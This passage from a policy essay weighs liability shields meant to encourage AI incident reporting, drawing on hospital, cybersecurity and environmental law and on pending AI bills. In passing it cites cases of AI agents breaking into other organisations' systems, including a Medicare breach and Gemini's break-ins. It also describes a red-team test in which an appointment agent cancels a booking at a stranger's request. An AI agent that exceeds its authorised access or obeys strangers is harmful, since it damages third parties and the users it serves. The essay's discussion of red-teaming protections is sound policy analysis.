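Harm immunity would end her claim against the company, even if she had the email. She could then recover money only from somebody else at fault, such as the clinic.

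| Shield | Can the patient use the report? | Can she use the logs and the email? | Most she can recover from the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence bar | No | Yes | $2 million |
| Penalty discount | Yes | Yes | $2 million |
| Sharing immunity | Yes | Yes | $2 million |
| Harm immunity | It wouldn't help | They wouldn't help | Nothing |

The patient recovers the $2 million only if she wins. Suppose she has a 60% chance of winning with the report and a 40% chance without it. Barring the report from evidence then cuts her expected recovery from $1.2 million to $800,000.

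That comparison assumes the company would have written the report anyway. If the company would have kept quiet without the shield, her chance would have been 40% with or without it, and without it the agency would have learned nothing. An evidence bar therefore hurts victims less when reporting is voluntary than when the law already requires it, although a bar on required reports might still lead companies to include more detail.

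In the break-even model, reporting became much more attractive when a shield cut its cost from $10 million to $2 million. An evidence bar would rarely save a company that much. It saves $400,000 in this example, and no shield can stop customers from leaving if the news gets out.

### The hospital privilege

The closest existing model for keeping incident reports out of court is the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. It lets hospitals send accounts of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which the federal government has listed as qualified to analyse them. An injured patient's lawyers generally can't obtain this material or use it in court. One exception is for criminal cases, where a judge can read the material privately and release it if it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

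The Act protects the hospital's analysis but not the underlying facts. Medical records, bills and other original records remain available to the patient, even if the hospital sends copies to the patient safety organisation.

Courts have disagreed about what counts as analysis. Many states require hospitals to write incident reports, and a hospital may want to keep those reports in its protected system too. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the Act didn't protect information that state rules required the hospital to record. Two years later, the court let hospitals keep such information in the protected system if they also met their duties to the state.

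Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In 2017, the state's supreme court ruled that the federal Act didn't override this right. But a federal appeals court sided with a hospital group in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), holding that a document can keep its protection even if the hospital also uses it for another purpose.

AI developers could face the same disputes. A company might write one root-cause analysis for its engineers, its insurer, California's emergency agency and a federal reporting programme. If the law protected only the federal report, lawyers could spend years arguing over whether the other copies were protected too. Until courts settled the question, a cautious company would assume that a plaintiff might read the analysis.

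Many hospitals have joined the programme anyway. In 2019, the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. The inspector general also said that uncertainty about the legal protections was one of the programme's problems.

It is harder to tell whether the privilege led staff to report more. The inspector general found that hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm to Medicare patients in October 2018, compared with 86% in October 2008, just before the Act's detailed rules took effect. But hospitals also replaced paper records with electronic ones in that decade, and the two studies may have counted differently.

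### The cybersecurity sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits for sharing a "cyber threat indicator", such as the internet address an attacker used. The Act also exempts the shared information from public-records requests and limits regulators' ability to use it against the company. Customers can still sue a company over the breach itself.

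The Department of Homeland Security built a programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, to exchange these indicators between companies and government agencies. In a 2024 report, the department's inspector general found that the number of participants had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The volume of shared information fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

The fall in volume is weaker evidence against liability shields than it seems, because the legal protections were the same in both years and so can't explain the change. The inspector general attributed the fall mainly to one federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about transferring its data. The programme also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

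The programme suggests that companies need something useful in return for sharing, as well as legal protection. An earlier inspector general's report, from 2020, found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

The Act also fits AI incidents poorly because a useful incident report describes the company's own mistakes, whereas an attacker's internet address reveals little about the company that shares it. The Frontier Model Forum treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools, and warns that confusing them could produce systems that do neither well.

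Companies also can't rely on the Act lasting. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily. In mid-November, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Act was due to expire again in December. The White House AI task force had just discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). These organizations would be deciding whether to report without knowing how long the law would protect them.

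### Why a discount needs a threat

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell explain why lighter penalties for companies that report themselves need not encourage wrongdoing.

Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the regulator catches 20% of violators. A company that keeps quiet expects to pay $200,000. If the regulator charges companies that come forward $190,000, reporting is cheaper. A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay almost as much as before, so the discount hardly weakens deterrence. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate companies that confess.

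For the discount to work:

reduced penalty < chance of getting caught × full penalty

The argument works only if companies that conceal violations run a real risk of getting caught. If the penalty is $1 million and the regulator catches only 1% of violators, keeping quiet costs an average of $10,000, so the reduced penalty would have to be less than that. A 50% discount would attract only companies that thought their chance of getting caught was above 50%.

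The argument is also about penalties paid to the state. If a court applied the same reasoning to the patient's $2 million claim, the company might pay her less than $400,000. Its incentives would hardly change, but she would have to cover more than $1.6 million herself.

### Polluters who report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a penalty discount since 1995. Its audit policy waives the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if a company meets nine conditions. The company must, for example:

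- report the violation within 21 days of discovering it
- find it before the government or a third party probably would have
- fix it, usually within 60 days
- not have a recent history of similar violations

A company that meets every condition except finding the violation through systematic checks still gets a 75% discount. In both cases the EPA can recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm, so the software company in the example probably couldn't have used a similar policy.

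Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the 75% discount should appeal to a company that thinks it has more than a 25% chance of getting caught, leaving aside the cost of fixing the violation and any lawsuits that follow.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to use the EPA's policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them. Facilities were also more likely to report violations when the law gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

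Regulators don't inspect facilities at random. They may target those with more violations, which also have more to report, so inspections may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory well.

Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from those facilities. The improvement suggests that this shift was reasonable, but the shift also gave companies another motive to report.

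*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared violations that companies reported themselves with violations that regulators found. The self-reported violations were typically minor and often concerned missing paperwork. Companies may have had few serious violations, or they may have had more and not reported them.

AI developers face much less inspection than factories do. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation of its AI law. A developer that saw a 5% chance of getting caught would gain at most $50,000 from a complete waiver of the fine, far less than the cost of a major lawsuit. A penalty discount would be worth more in the EU, where the maximum fine is much higher, but only if developers expected the AI Office to find unreported incidents.

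### AI safe harbours

Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This wording more naturally covers liability for a report and the act of sharing it than liability for the harm being reported. They cite environmental and financial regulation as models and would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Three of the ten authors worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from the protection but could also face those punishments.

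Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers in a voluntary system pay money in advance, like a deposit, and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. This could give developers a reason to report without taking anything away from victims, although someone would have to judge whether they had acted in good faith.

GovAI wants to pilot safe harbours. In Europe, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls for stronger incentives for voluntary reporting and a broader reading of the existing duty to report. It also notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Medicare breach.

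Several US bills contain more specific terms. Two House bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make reporting mandatory for certain developers. The Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create a voluntary system. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, would offer immunity from liability for harm.

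| Bill | What the developer does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports within 7 days | An evidence bar, and limits on regulators' use of the report |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports within 72 hours | Limited access to the report inside government |
| Secure AI Development Act | Reports if it wishes | Confidentiality, with existing legal privileges preserved |
| SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report | Immunity for catastrophic harm that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly |

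#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

This bill, introduced on 25 June according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), has the most detailed shield of the four. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer or demand it through legal discovery. The same would apply to drafts and messages the developer wrote for the "sole purpose" of reporting. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the submitted information to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty, but they could use it to respond to a danger.

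A victim could still sue using "information obtained independently of the report". If the clinic's software company were covered, the patient could still use the logs and the email. The "sole purpose" test would probably not protect an analysis that the company also wrote for its engineers. That test is stricter than the *BayCare* court's reading of the hospital law, and it would make companies think carefully about who else receives a report.

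Victims of a breach can have very different amounts of evidence of their own. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions from its records, so it could have sued OpenAI without seeing any report. Services Australia hadn't noticed the Medicare breach and would have had to start from OpenAI's email. The shield might not cover that email, because OpenAI wrote it to warn the agency, not to file a report with the US government.

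Independence could also be hard to prove. If a regulator read about the skipped test in a report and then asked the company for the engineer's email, the company could argue that the regulator knew to ask only because of the report. The bill doesn't specify who would have to prove where the information came from.

#### The other federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would restrict reports to officials who need them, but its reporting section doesn't bar their use in court. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and those who did could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. Developers would consider these legal risks when deciding how much to admit. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act would also stop states from imposing their own new incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks.

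The Senate bill would exempt voluntary reports from public-records laws. A company wouldn't lose attorney-client privilege or trade-secret protection by submitting one, which would remove one risk of sharing a lawyer's findings with outsiders. But a plaintiff could still ask the company for its own copy if no existing privilege covered it.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. None of the three federal bills described here appears to have become law by early December.

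According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the White House AI task force urged federal agencies in November to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith. The recommendation was meant to help companies hit by AI-driven attacks, so a developer whose own agent broke into another company might not qualify.

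#### Immunity in Illinois

SB 3444 would offer developers liability protection in exchange for publishing their safety plans and a transparency report. They wouldn't have to admit any particular failure, so these disclosures wouldn't fill an incident database. Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

According to Tolomia (2026), OpenAI supported the bill, which would shield AI companies from lawsuits. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a weak standard for corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill that combined incident reporting with liability for serious harm to children.

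The state senate sent SB 3444 back to a committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois has since adopted SB 315, the reporting law described earlier. SB 3444 covers only catastrophic harms, so it would not have affected the patient in the example, and its immunity would have mattered most in the incidents with the most victims.

Other politicians want to make AI companies easier to sue. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Trump administration's support for using legal liability to enforce AI safety. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Stricter liability could work well with an evidence bar, because a company would have more to lose if somebody exposed a hidden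 incident, but its own report wouldn't add to the evidence against it.

### Protecting outside researchers

Outside researchers also find flaws in AI systems, and they need protection from the companies whose products they test. Suppose a researcher sets up a fake clinic to test an AI appointment agent and finds that it will cancel a patient's booking at a stranger's request. The test may break the software company's terms of use, and the company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue under anti-hacking law.

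*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes two commitments from AI companies. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for this work, since a suspension could end a project without a lawsuit.

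Existing legal protection for researchers is incomplete. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, and the policy may not cover research into biased or dangerous AI answers, because such research often doesn't involve a security weakness. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this kind of research.

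The federal bills mostly give researchers a place to send reports. The Senate bill would let academics submit them, and the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public do so. But neither bill's reporting section would stop a developer from suing a researcher who had broken the developer's terms.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, recommends a standard form for reporting flaws and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer. Sharing reports this way could matter a lot for AI because many products use the same few models, so a single flaw may affect all of them.

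Protecting researchers is better for victims than protecting companies, because victims lose no evidence and may gain some. It also makes hiding a flaw riskier, so a company that thinks a researcher is likely to find the fault in its appointment agent has more reason to report it first. The main danger is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, so the protection should exclude anyone who harms users, keeps their data or demands money.

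### How a shield could backfire

A shield could make carelessness cheaper for companies. Suppose the test the software company skipped would have cost $50,000 and removed a 5% chance of causing the patient's $2 million loss. The company weighs that $50,000 against the damages it expects to pay if it skips the test.

| Situation | Patient's chance of winning | Expected damages | Is the test worth paying for? |
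|---|---|---|---|
| She can use a candid report | 60% | $60,000 | Yes |
| An evidence bar covers the report | 40% | $40,000 | No |
| The company writes no report | 40% | $40,000 | No |
| Harm immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

Barring incident reports from use as evidence makes a company less careful only if it would have reported candidly without that protection. If it would otherwise have stayed silent, its incentive to be careful is unchanged. Immunity from liability for the harm itself removes the threat of damages altogether. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop for developers' other obligations.

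SB 3444 addresses this objection by excluding reckless and intentional harm from its liability shield. People harmed by ordinary carelessness would still have no remedy, and skipping one test might count only as carelessness. Ignoring the engineer's warning might count as recklessness, but the patient would need the email to prove it, so a law with this exclusion must also keep a company's ordinary records available as evidence. A judge could read the protected report privately to check for recklessness, as judges can already do with hospital material that may contain evidence of a crime.

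Companies could also abuse an evidence bar by putting incriminating documents into a report and then claiming the whole file was privileged. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the facts, so that an email written before the incident stays available as evidence even if the company attaches a copy. This helps only victims who know they have a claim. The patient may think the clinic lost her booking, and she wouldn't learn otherwise from a confidential report. Lawmakers could shield only companies that tell the people affected, though some companies would then prefer not to report.

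The EPA's experience also suggests that companies will report trivial events and hide serious ones. A developer could file 500 reports about minor glitches and present itself as unusually open. To discourage this, a law could limit the shield to events the developer reported accurately, so that the 500 minor reports wouldn't protect it from liability for a major event it hid.

A deadline would stop companies from waiting to see whether an incident leaks. Without one, the software company would have no reason to use the shield until a journalist called. The EPA addresses this by requiring companies to report a violation within 21 days and before others find it. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them, so a rule like the EPA's wouldn't have rewarded that confirmation.

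Lawmakers could also let the shield expire after a trial of, say, three years unless they renewed it. Reports filed during the trial would have to stay protected afterwards, or companies would hold back as the end approached. Searching a sample of developers' logs from before and during the trial would show whether developers had begun to report a larger share of serious incidents. This would be a better measure of success than the number of reports, which developers can easily increase.
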